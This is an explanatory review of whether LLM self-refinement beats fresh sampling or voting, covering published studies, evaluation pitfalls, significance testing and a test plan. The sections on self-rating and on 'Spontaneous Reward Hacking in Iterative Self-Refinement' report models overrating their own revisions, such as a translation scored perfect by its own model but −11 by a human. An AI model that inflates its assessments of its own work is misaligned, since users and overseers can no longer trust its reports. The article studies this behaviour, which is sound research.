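Studies of self-refinement often compared several model calls with a single call. A fairer test gives every method the same number of calls, and Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They compared multi-agent debate with self-consistency. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Self-consistency samples several independent answers and takes the most common one.

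Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated the whole GSM8K test set for two rounds. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

Debate with nine responses did about as well as voting among three. The second round of debate added nothing, while adding three more responses to the vote raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Counting responses also understates the computation debate needs, because each revision has to read the other copies' answers. Huang and colleagues think debate works mainly as an indirect form of voting. Their plain self-correction loop, which they ran on a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, lowered accuracy and so did worse than either debate or voting.

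Voting works because a model's wrong answers tend to scatter while its right ones agree. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least five of nine attempts are right is 90%. But if it has a 40% chance and always makes the same mistake when it fails, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so voting does worse than a single attempt.

Voting also requires answers that can match. Two solutions to a word problem may reach 42 by different steps, and a program can still count both as votes for it. But two translations of a paragraph are almost never identical, so nine translations would normally get one vote each. The same is true of essays, emails and most summaries.

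The closest equivalent for translation is to choose the version most similar to all the others, using a score such as COMET. A reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers, can also pick the best candidate. Both methods require running a second model and relying on its scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), found that many reward models still do badly on unfamiliar kinds of question or format, and that those that write out a critique are usually slower. In translation, the human comparisons showed that picking from revisions instead of independent attempts improves fluency but loses some accuracy.

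### Repairing code or starting again

Code can't be put to a simple vote, but it can be run against tests. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Theo Olausson and colleagues asked whether a model that has written a failing program should repair it or write a new one. Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the error from the failed test, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a corrected version. The researchers counted these repairs against the budget and compared the results with those from spending the same budget on new programs.

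The gains from repair were often modest, varied a lot between sets of problems and sometimes disappeared. Repair worked better when the models first wrote a wide range of programs than when they repaired one program many times. It also succeeded more often when a stronger model or a person provided better explanations of the bug. The models had test results to work from, which is more help than a plain retry gives. These models are several generations old and the rates will have changed, but fresh attempts are still the right comparison.

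### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with models trained to reason, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models. They used the 30 mathematics problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For revision, the model answered each problem eight times in a row, and they scored only the last answer. For independent sampling, they took a majority vote on the mathematics problems and chose the program that passed the most tests on the programming problems.

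Independent sampling did better than repeated revision on both sets when each produced the same number of solutions. On the mathematics problems, the short request "Please re-answer." worked better than asking the model to review its answer and find problems. With the longer request, the Qwen3 models sometimes got worse from round to round.

To test whether voting explained independent sampling's advantage, Gu and colleagues also took a vote among the successive revisions. This brought no improvement in mathematics. In programming, independent sampling stayed ahead, but choosing the best program from the whole chain of revisions narrowed the gap, because some chains contained a correct program that a later revision broke.

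Another possibility is that a long conversation confuses the model. To test this, they put unrelated code before the programming questions and sampled answers independently. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone did not lower its accuracy.

The remaining explanation was that the models stopped looking for new solutions. With earlier answers in its context, Gemini 2.5 Flash did much less reasoning, averaging fewer than 2,000 tokens after several rounds. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.88 between programs it wrote independently and 0.97 between successive revisions. In one chain on an AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth solutions, with nearly the same wording.

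This is good evidence that revision explores less, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not tokens. A model that thinks less in later rounds uses fewer tokens, so eight rounds of revision may have used far fewer than eight independent attempts. The gap might have been smaller if both methods had used the same number of tokens.

With precise feedback, revision caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers gave the models the errors from all the tests, including those normally hidden, and users rarely have tests that thorough.

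### Results that favour revision

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models on two years of AIME papers and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model had three, six or nine calls per question, with up to 4,096 output tokens per call. It used them either for independent attempts, which were combined by a vote, or for successive attempts, in which it saw its earlier reasoning and an instruction that began "Wait, continue your analysis." The successive attempts won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one.

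The table gives accuracy with six calls, first for successive attempts and then for independent ones.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.0, 46.7 | 60.6, 57.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0, 53.3 | 72.7, 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.7, 30.0 | 65.7, 63.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7, 30.0 | 80.3, 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 63.3, 43.3 | 74.8, 73.7 |

The length limit probably explains the largest gap, 46.7 points for Qwen3-235B. Alibaba reported that this model scored about 70% on AIME 2025 with room to write long answers, so a vote among six attempts should not score as low as 30%. A hard competition problem can easily take more than 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that reaches the limit has no answer, and the grading program leaves it out of the vote. A successive attempt can complete the unfinished reasoning from the one before. On the two AIME exams, successive attempts led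 by an average of 32 points for the two Qwen models and nine for the other three.

The remaining advantage is also uncertain. In the main results, GPT-OSS-120B reaches 66.7% on AIME 2024 with six successive attempts, ten points ahead of independent voting. In the paper's comparison of seven voting methods, the same model reaches at most 56.7% with six successive attempts, which would tie with independent voting. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

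An equal token budget also doesn't mean an equal bill. Sharma and Chopra match the tokens the model may write. If each of six rounds used its full allowance and the next round read everything before it, the model would also read 61,440 tokens of its own earlier text. At Sol's prices without caching, that would add 50% to the output cost. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the longer wait is a real drawback.

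The two papers are less opposed than they look. Gu and colleagues allowed their open models up to 32,000 tokens, enough to finish most answers, and found that later rounds mostly repeated earlier ones. Sharma and Chopra gave each attempt a small token limit, so a second round could do work the first had left undone. Running out of space is a different problem from finishing with an answer that may be wrong, and a user whose model keeps running out should ask it to continue or raise the limit.

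They also tried the two methods on jokes, which have no right answer to vote for. GPT-OSS-120B's independent jokes covered a wider range of subjects, and its successive ones used a richer vocabulary. Neither measure shows which jokes were funnier. But starting afresh each time looks like the better use of the calls for someone who wants several ideas to choose from.

With a reliable checker, retries can outperform independent attempts when the budget is very large. *ReAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to make good use of retries, compares the two on AIME 2025 with a small Qwen model. One method makes only independent attempts, while the other makes half as many first attempts and allows a second whenever a verifier marks the first as wrong. Independent attempts did slightly better with only a few responses, but at larger budgets the verifier-guided method needed about 1.7 times fewer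 responses to match the success rate of 2,048 independent ones. Success here means that at least one response is right, so a user would still need the verifier to find it. Because the retries relied on external feedback, the result doesn't show that an unaided retry is worthwhile.

### Choosing for 1,000 texts

Suppose a shop wants to translate 1,000 product descriptions of about 150 words each into German. It has no reference translations, and it currently pays $2.90 to have GPT-6.2 Sol translate all of them once, without visible or hidden reasoning.

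One retry brings the bill to $6.70. It is the obvious option to try first because it produced most of the improvement in the translation studies and needs nothing else. The four-step prompt costs $18.00, which is justified only if it works clearly better than the retry on these particular texts, and the published averages give little reason to expect that.

Four independent translations cost $11.60, but someone still has to choose between them. If Sol reads the source and all four candidates and picks the best, the total comes to about $14.00, and the shop relies on a model's judgement of its own work. Independent attempts would be much better suited to 1,000 arithmetic problems. With answers of the same length, three attempts at each problem would cost $8.70, a program could count the votes at no extra cost, and the shop would know to check any problem with three different answers.

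GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol, at $8 and $40 per million, so one translation by Astra also comes to $11.60. That is less than the four-step prompt costs on Sol, and it takes only one call. Switching to a stronger model may also improve a translation more than any amount of revision could. In the literary translation tests by Tan and colleagues, the four weakest Qwen models never came within six points of GPT-4o's first translation, however they revised. But Sol and Astra may be much closer on simple product descriptions.

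A higher effort setting can make the model with the lower list price cost more. Willison's drawing cost more with Sol at maximum effort than with Astra at high effort, so the shop should compare actual bills rather than list prices. It could translate 50 descriptions with Sol plus a retry, translate the same 50 once with Astra, and have a German speaker compare the results without knowing which is which. At the prices above, the model calls for that test would cost 92 cents, and the German speaker's time would cost much more.

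## How to tell whether a reported gain is real

A reported gain from self-refinement is the difference between the scores before and after revision. The revised score may be too high because an answer key or a biased judge helped produce it, and the first score may be too low because the initial prompt left out part of the task. A reader can check for these problems in roughly the order a paper presents its work, from the procedure to the tables.

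### Stopping on the right answer

The stopping rule comes first, because it can guarantee that accuracy won't fall, whatever the model does. With oracle labels, Huang and colleagues sent only wrong answers back for revision, so GPT-3.5 had no right answers to spoil and its break rate was zero. With *b* = 0, the formula for accuracy after revision shrinks to

$$p' = p + (1-p)c$$

which can't be lower than *p*. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K this way, and lost 1.2 points without the labels.

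Results on CommonSenseQA show that such a gain requires little ability. With labels, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% in at most two revisions, while without them it finished at 41.8%. Each question has five options, so a program that tried the remaining options at random would fix a quarter of the errors on its first try and a third of the rest on its second. It would therefore fix half the errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%, which accounts for 12.1 of the 13.9 points GPT-3.5 gained with labels.

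Other studies use labels less openly. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* gives two well-known examples from 2023. In RCI, the experimenters used labels to avoid revising answers that were already right. In Reflexion, the feedback on HotpotQA was based on whether the model's answer exactly matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues complain that some papers mention their use of labels only in less prominent sections. Accuracy that never falls, in any round or on any test, is a warning sign, because unaided revision usually makes at least a few right answers wrong. Picking the best round after seeing the test scores is a milder form of the same problem.

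Using correctness labels is realistic when a user could also get them. For example, a user could run a short program to check whether a text contains every word on a list, or whether an expression in the Game of 24 equals 24. In such cases the gain is real, but part of it comes from the checker.

### What the first prompt left out

The word-inclusion task from Self-Refine is the clearest case of a weak starting point. The model must write a text that uses every word in a list of 20 to 30. Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts on GPT-3.5, then wrote a better first prompt and applied the original revision prompts to its output. The scores measure how well the text covers the list.

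| First prompt | First answer, one call | After revision, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, in the rerun | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| New prompt that asks for all the words | 81.8 | 75.1 |

The original first prompt contains ten examples of word lists with matching sentences, but no instruction to use every word. The model gets this main requirement only during revision, through a feedback prompt to identify the missing words. Adding one line to the first prompt, "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts", gave better results with one call than the revision loop did with seven.

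The paper shows both outputs for one list of 30 words. With the original prompt, the model used 16 of the words in a single sentence about a toddler removing plaster from a wall. With the new prompt, it used 29, all but "rest", in a winter scene of about 250 words.

The new prompt also asked for a paragraph, whereas the original examples had single sentences. Some of the increase in score probably came from the extra space. This doesn't support the reported gain from revision, because a first prompt can ask for a paragraph too. But it might help explain why revision then lowered the score. The original feedback prompt still refers to "the sentence", and a model that shortens a paragraph to one sentence will lose words.

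A complete first prompt doesn't remove every gain on this task. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 lists of about 30 words and asked it from the start to include all of them, though in a single sentence. About 2% of its first attempts contained the full list, and about 20% did by the fifth revision. Missing words are easy to find, so revision can help when the first answer is poor.

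Kamoi and colleagues found mismatches between the first prompts and the later ones in Self-Refine. In the dialogue task, the first prompt lists the traits of a good reply but also instructs the model to make the reply "not interesting" and "not very engaging". The feedback prompt then has the model score replies on how interesting and engaging they are. In the task of turning positive reviews into negative ones, some examples in the first prompt show other conversions, such as positive to neutral, while all the revision examples have negative reviews as the target.

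#### Conditions for a fair test

Their survey distinguishes whether a model can improve its own best answer from whether the final output beats what other methods produce.

To test whether revision improves an answer, researchers have to start from what the survey calls the "best-possible initial responses". They must put as much effort into the first answer as into the revision and give it the same information. A system that searches the web only while revising doesn't meet this condition, because it could have searched before answering. To test whether the final output is better than what other methods produce, researchers can start from a weak answer, but they must compare the result with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. Neither test can use labels that a user wouldn't have.

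By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of unaided self-correction in work published up to May 2024, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. They also say that negative results should come from a strong revision prompt, because wording can change the result. GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, for example, disappeared when other researchers used neutral wording.

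Revision can still look better than it is when only the revision prompt includes extra help. On one benchmark, Stav and colleagues invited their models to reason step by step only when revising. Revision can also look worse than it is if the follow-up omits the original task, as in the 12-round experiment on vague and specific requests.

#### In defence of ordinary first prompts

Applying the "best possible" standard strictly would rule out results that matter to users. Someone who asks for a cover letter often can't list every requirement in advance, and finds out what the letter lacks by reading it. If an ordinary prompt followed by a request to improve the result produces better letters than the ordinary prompt alone, that gain is useful, even if an expert could have written a prompt that achieved it in one call. It is an answer to the survey's question about final output, and papers should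 report it as a better way of working, not as evidence that the model can find its own mistakes.

The defence fails when the missing requirement fits in one line and the researchers already knew it, as they did with the word lists. A reader can check whether the follow-up instruction would have made sense in the first prompt. "Include the missing concepts" could easily have been written there as "include all the concepts". "Translate again for a better version" contains almost nothing that could have gone in the first prompt except the request for high quality, so this objection applies much less to the translation results.

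### Three controls for the second call

A revised answer differs from a first answer in several ways. It is a new sample, generated with a complete draft in the model's context. The model may also have read the task twice or followed a special procedure. Any of these differences could explain a gain, and separate controls can isolate the effect of each.

| Control | What the model does | Explanation it tests |
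|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | Answers the original prompt again in a new chat | A new draw was enough |
| Repeated prompt | Answers once, with the task printed twice | Reading the task twice was enough |
| Plain retry | Revises its draft after a bare request for a better version | Seeing a draft was enough, without the procedure |

#### A fresh sample

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It always gets 500 of them right and has a 60% chance on each of the other 500, so it gets about 800 right on the first attempt. If it answers all of them again in a new chat, it will fix about 120 of its 200 errors and miss about 120 questions that it got right before. Its score will still be about 800, and the 60% fix rate will be due to chance rather than self-correction.

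In general, if *q* is the model's chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt, the chance that the first attempt is wrong and the second is right is *q*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse is the same. A count of corrected errors is therefore of little use without a count of new ones. If the experimenters in this example used labels to keep the answers that were already right, the fresh attempts alone would raise accuracy from 80% to 92%.

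Revising only the outputs that look bad also inflates the measured gain, even without labels. A bad output is partly bad luck, so a new attempt will tend to be better whether or not the model has seen the last one. A method that votes among several answers or picks the best needs to be compared with fresh samples generated with the same amount of compute.

Stav and colleagues couldn't have run this control, because at their temperature of zero a fresh sample would normally repeat the first answer.

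#### A repeated prompt

A language model processes text from left to right, so it can't use later words when it processes earlier ones. If the answer options come before the question, for instance, the model processes them without access to the question. Repeating the whole prompt avoids this problem, because the model can use the full first copy when it processes each word of the second.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance would produce only three or four significant improvements in 70 tests. Padding the prompt to the same length with full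 stops brought no improvement, so the extra length didn't cause the gains.

Repeating the prompt helped most on tasks that the researchers had designed to show its effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly gave the 25th name in a list of 50 21% of the time when it received the prompt once, and 97% of the time when the prompt was repeated. When the models reasoned step by step, they did better with repetition in only five of 28 tests and worse in one. Leviathan and colleagues suggest this is because a model often restates the task anyway when it starts to reason.

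The effect of repetition may also depend on which part of the prompt is repeated. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier (2024) repeated only the question within the prompt and found neither benefit nor harm on three question-answering datasets.

Many follow-ups repeat the task. In the direct comparison between translating again and the four-step prompt, each request contained the source text, so some of the gain from retrying could have come from the source appearing twice. Repetition can't explain all of the gain, because Wu, Troshin and colleagues still found an improvement without repeating the source in their follow-up. GPT-4o-mini's first retry raised COMET-22 by 1.05 points with the source repeated and by 0.64 without, but the two studies used different languages, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of repetition. Printing the source twice in the first prompt would measure that effect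 directly.

#### A plain retry

A structured method such as the four-step translation prompt draws extra samples, repeats the source, shows the model its own draft and adds a procedure. Any of these could cause a gain, so beating a single direct answer doesn't show which one helped. If the method beats a fresh sample and a repeated prompt but only ties with a plain retry, the gain came from seeing the draft, and the procedure added computation without improving the result. The research step in translation showed roughly this pattern when it was compared with a plain retry.

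### Who scored the result

#### Models that rate their own revisions

The paper *Pride and Prejudice* tested six models on translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model marked the errors in its own translation and revised it, for up to ten rounds. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, and scores ranged from 0 (perfect) to −25. For three of the models, a graduate student marked 50 of the Yoruba translations on the same scale.

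| Model | First answer: human score, own score | After ten rounds: human score, own score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0, −6.9 | −15.1, −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2, −2.6 | −21.9, 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3, −8.9 | −18.3, −0.7 |

By their own ratings, all three models ended up with nearly perfect translations. By the human ratings, none improved noticeably.

One sentence quotes a scientist whose 4-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first version described four rats without diabetes "that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored it −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but had not corrected the errors about the rats and the diabetes. The human rater still scored it −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to 0.

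Part of this inflation is built into the procedure. Xu and colleagues accepted a revision only if the model rated it higher than the previous version, so the model's own score could not fall. Because the ratings are noisy, choosing the highest-rated text tends to select one that was rated too highly. The same inflation appeared in a side experiment without revision, in which Llama-2-7B generated independent translations of each sentence and kept the one it rated highest. It overrated its output by 8.75 points with one sample and by 20.9 points with 32.

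The human scores come from a single rater who compared the translations with an English reference, and the models were weak at Yoruba. A model with little ability in the source language can't detect its own mistakes, so the overrating may well be smaller for German. When a separate critic marked the errors, all three models improved, and GPT-4 got the 4-month-old mice right. But the critic had access to the reference translation, so this is another result obtained with oracle information.

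#### Ratings with and without the conversation

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in essay editing. They took 23 personal essays for college applications and had one model play both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. They did four runs per essay, varying how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. Three human annotators scored each version with the same marking guide, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

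GPT-3.5's ratings of its edited essays rose well above the human ratings and stayed high in the last round, when the human ratings fell. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of ratings kept rising. GPT-4 also overrated its edits, but by less, and the human ratings of its later versions rose.

Pan and colleagues also gave each version to a judge that was the same model but hadn't seen the earlier rounds. For GPT-3.5, this judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap between judge and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different amounts of the history. The researchers think a shared history leads both roles to misread the marking guide in the same ways.

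Scoring each answer in a new chat is therefore a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough. In the Yoruba experiment, the models saw only the latest version at each step and still overrated it badly. Judges can also be erratic as well as biased, whether or not they see the earlier conversation. In one GPT-3.5 run that Pan and colleagues published, the judge cut an essay's mark for detail from 9 to 7 even though the author model had returned it unchanged.

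#### Translation scores

Trained scores such as COMET and MetricX aren't built to favor a particular model's output, but they become biased once they are used to choose it. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, used one score to select the best, and then evaluated the selected translations with many other scores. Each row shows which score was used for selection, except the top row, which is an ordinary translation without selection. Lower is better for MetricX only.

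| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET-22 | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.58 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 69.4 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| CometKiwi | 1.46 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 55.3 |

Each of the three trained scores is highest for translations selected with that same score. Selecting with one score and evaluating with another is the usual remedy, but it isn't sufficient. In the table, translations selected with MetricX gained 3.2 points on XCOMET. Yet when people did professional-style error marking on 400 passages in each of six language pairs, selection with a single score did no better than no selection. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the scores are biased towards fluent but inaccurate translations. Human raters did prefer translations selected by best average rank across several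 scores.

Pombal and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the general problem metric interference. It is direct when a system uses a score to choose among outputs, and indirect when the score influenced the model earlier, for example through filtering of its training data. They expect direct interference to do more harm. A paper that doesn't use a score to select outputs can therefore still evaluate them with one that influenced the model's training.

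In the translation studies, direct interference can't explain the gain from a plain retry, which keeps the second answer without any selection. In the best-of-30 results from Wu, Troshin and colleagues, however, CometKiwi selected the winning translations. They evaluated with other metrics for this reason, but one of these, COMET-22, comes from the same family as CometKiwi. Their comparison of revisions with independent attempts is more reliable than their comparison of either with a first translation, because CometKiwi selected from both pools.

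*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) has a more careful design. It uses one CometKiwi model only to select translations, five other metrics to evaluate them, and human raters to check the English–Japanese results. Two of the five metrics, BLEU and ChrF++, measure style poorly but are less likely to share the selector's biases. When metrics give conflicting results, as COMET-22 and MetricX did for Gemini's retries, the human comparison should carry more weight than the number of metrics that improved.

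### Noise, and differences people notice

When a model answers the same questions before and after revision, the questions on which nothing changed carry no information about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test, the standard tool here, looks only at the *f* answers that revision fixed and the *b* answers that it broke. If revision made no difference on balance, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and

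$$z = \frac{f-b}{\sqrt{f+b}}$$

would land between about −2 and 2 in 19 cases out of 20. The same arithmetic works for human preferences, with votes for and against the revised version and without the ties. The table applies it to results from Stav and colleagues and from Wu, Troshin and colleagues.

| Comparison | For revision | Against | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT puzzles | 34 | 1 | 5.6 |
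| DeepSeek V3.1 on HLE | 30 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH, multiple choice | 51 | 53 | −0.2 |
| Second translation against first, fluency | 88 | 42 | 4.0 |
| Second translation against first, accuracy | 100 | 95 | 0.4 |

The SAT gain and the fluency gain are clearly larger than the noise, but the accuracy gain in translation is not. Stav and colleagues mark DeepSeek's gain on HLE as significant at the 5% level, but it reaches that level only in a one-sided test, which assumes that revision can't do harm. Given the record of revision on multiple-choice questions, a two-sided test is more appropriate. It also matters what error bars represent, since those on the human preferences in *Ladders in Chaos* cover one standard error each way, about half the width of a 95% interval.

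The formula also gives the size of test that a study needs. If *d* is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and *g* is the net gain, *z* reaches 2 at about

$$n = \frac{4d}{g^2}$$

questions. Suppose revision fixes 6% of all answers and breaks 4%. Then *d* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.02, so the test needs 1,000 questions, and even then it would miss the gain about half the time. With 2,000, it would miss it about one time in five. Many of the published comparisons have 200 questions or fewer, which is enough to detect a gain like the one on SAT but not a gain of two points. Huang and colleagues declined to analyse how answers changed on their 100 HotpotQA questions for this reason.

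A large test has the opposite problem, because it can make a trivial difference statistically significant. In the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, a gain of 0.1 points on COMET-22 was significant at p < 0.001, though no reader would notice it. Even a gap of three XCOMET points made no difference to the human raters there. GPT-4o-mini's first retry gained a similar 2.8 XCOMET points on short segments. Those retries weren't selected by score, so the gain is more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that readers would prefer the result. The fluency votes for Qwen3-32B are better evidence of what readers prefer.

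### A test plan

Someone who wants to know whether revision helps on their own work can run a small version of these checks.

1. Write the first prompt with care, and move into it every requirement that the follow-up would mention. Leave the follow-up with only what nobody could have known before reading a draft.
2. Choose the number of rounds, the answer to keep and the smallest gain that would justify the cost before looking at any results.
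3. Collect typical tasks. A pilot of 100 gives a rough value for *d*, and the formula above then gives the size of the full test.
4. Run five versions with the same model, settings and length limit: the first answer, a fresh sample, the prompt printed twice, a plain retry and the structured method, if there is one. Record the tokens each version uses, and give the cheaper ones extra samples if the method picks from several answers.
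5. Keep the answer key and the reference texts away from the model and from the stopping rule.
6. For questions with a right answer, count the fixed, broken and unreadable answers separately. For prose, show people pairs of versions in random order, without saying which is the revision, and ask about accuracy and fluency separately. If a model has to judge, use a different one in a new chat, and compare its verdicts with human ones on at least 50 pairs.
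7. Compare the versions in pairs on the same tasks. Use the structured method only if it beats the plain retry by the margin chosen in advance, and use the retry only if it beats the fresh sample and the repeated prompt.
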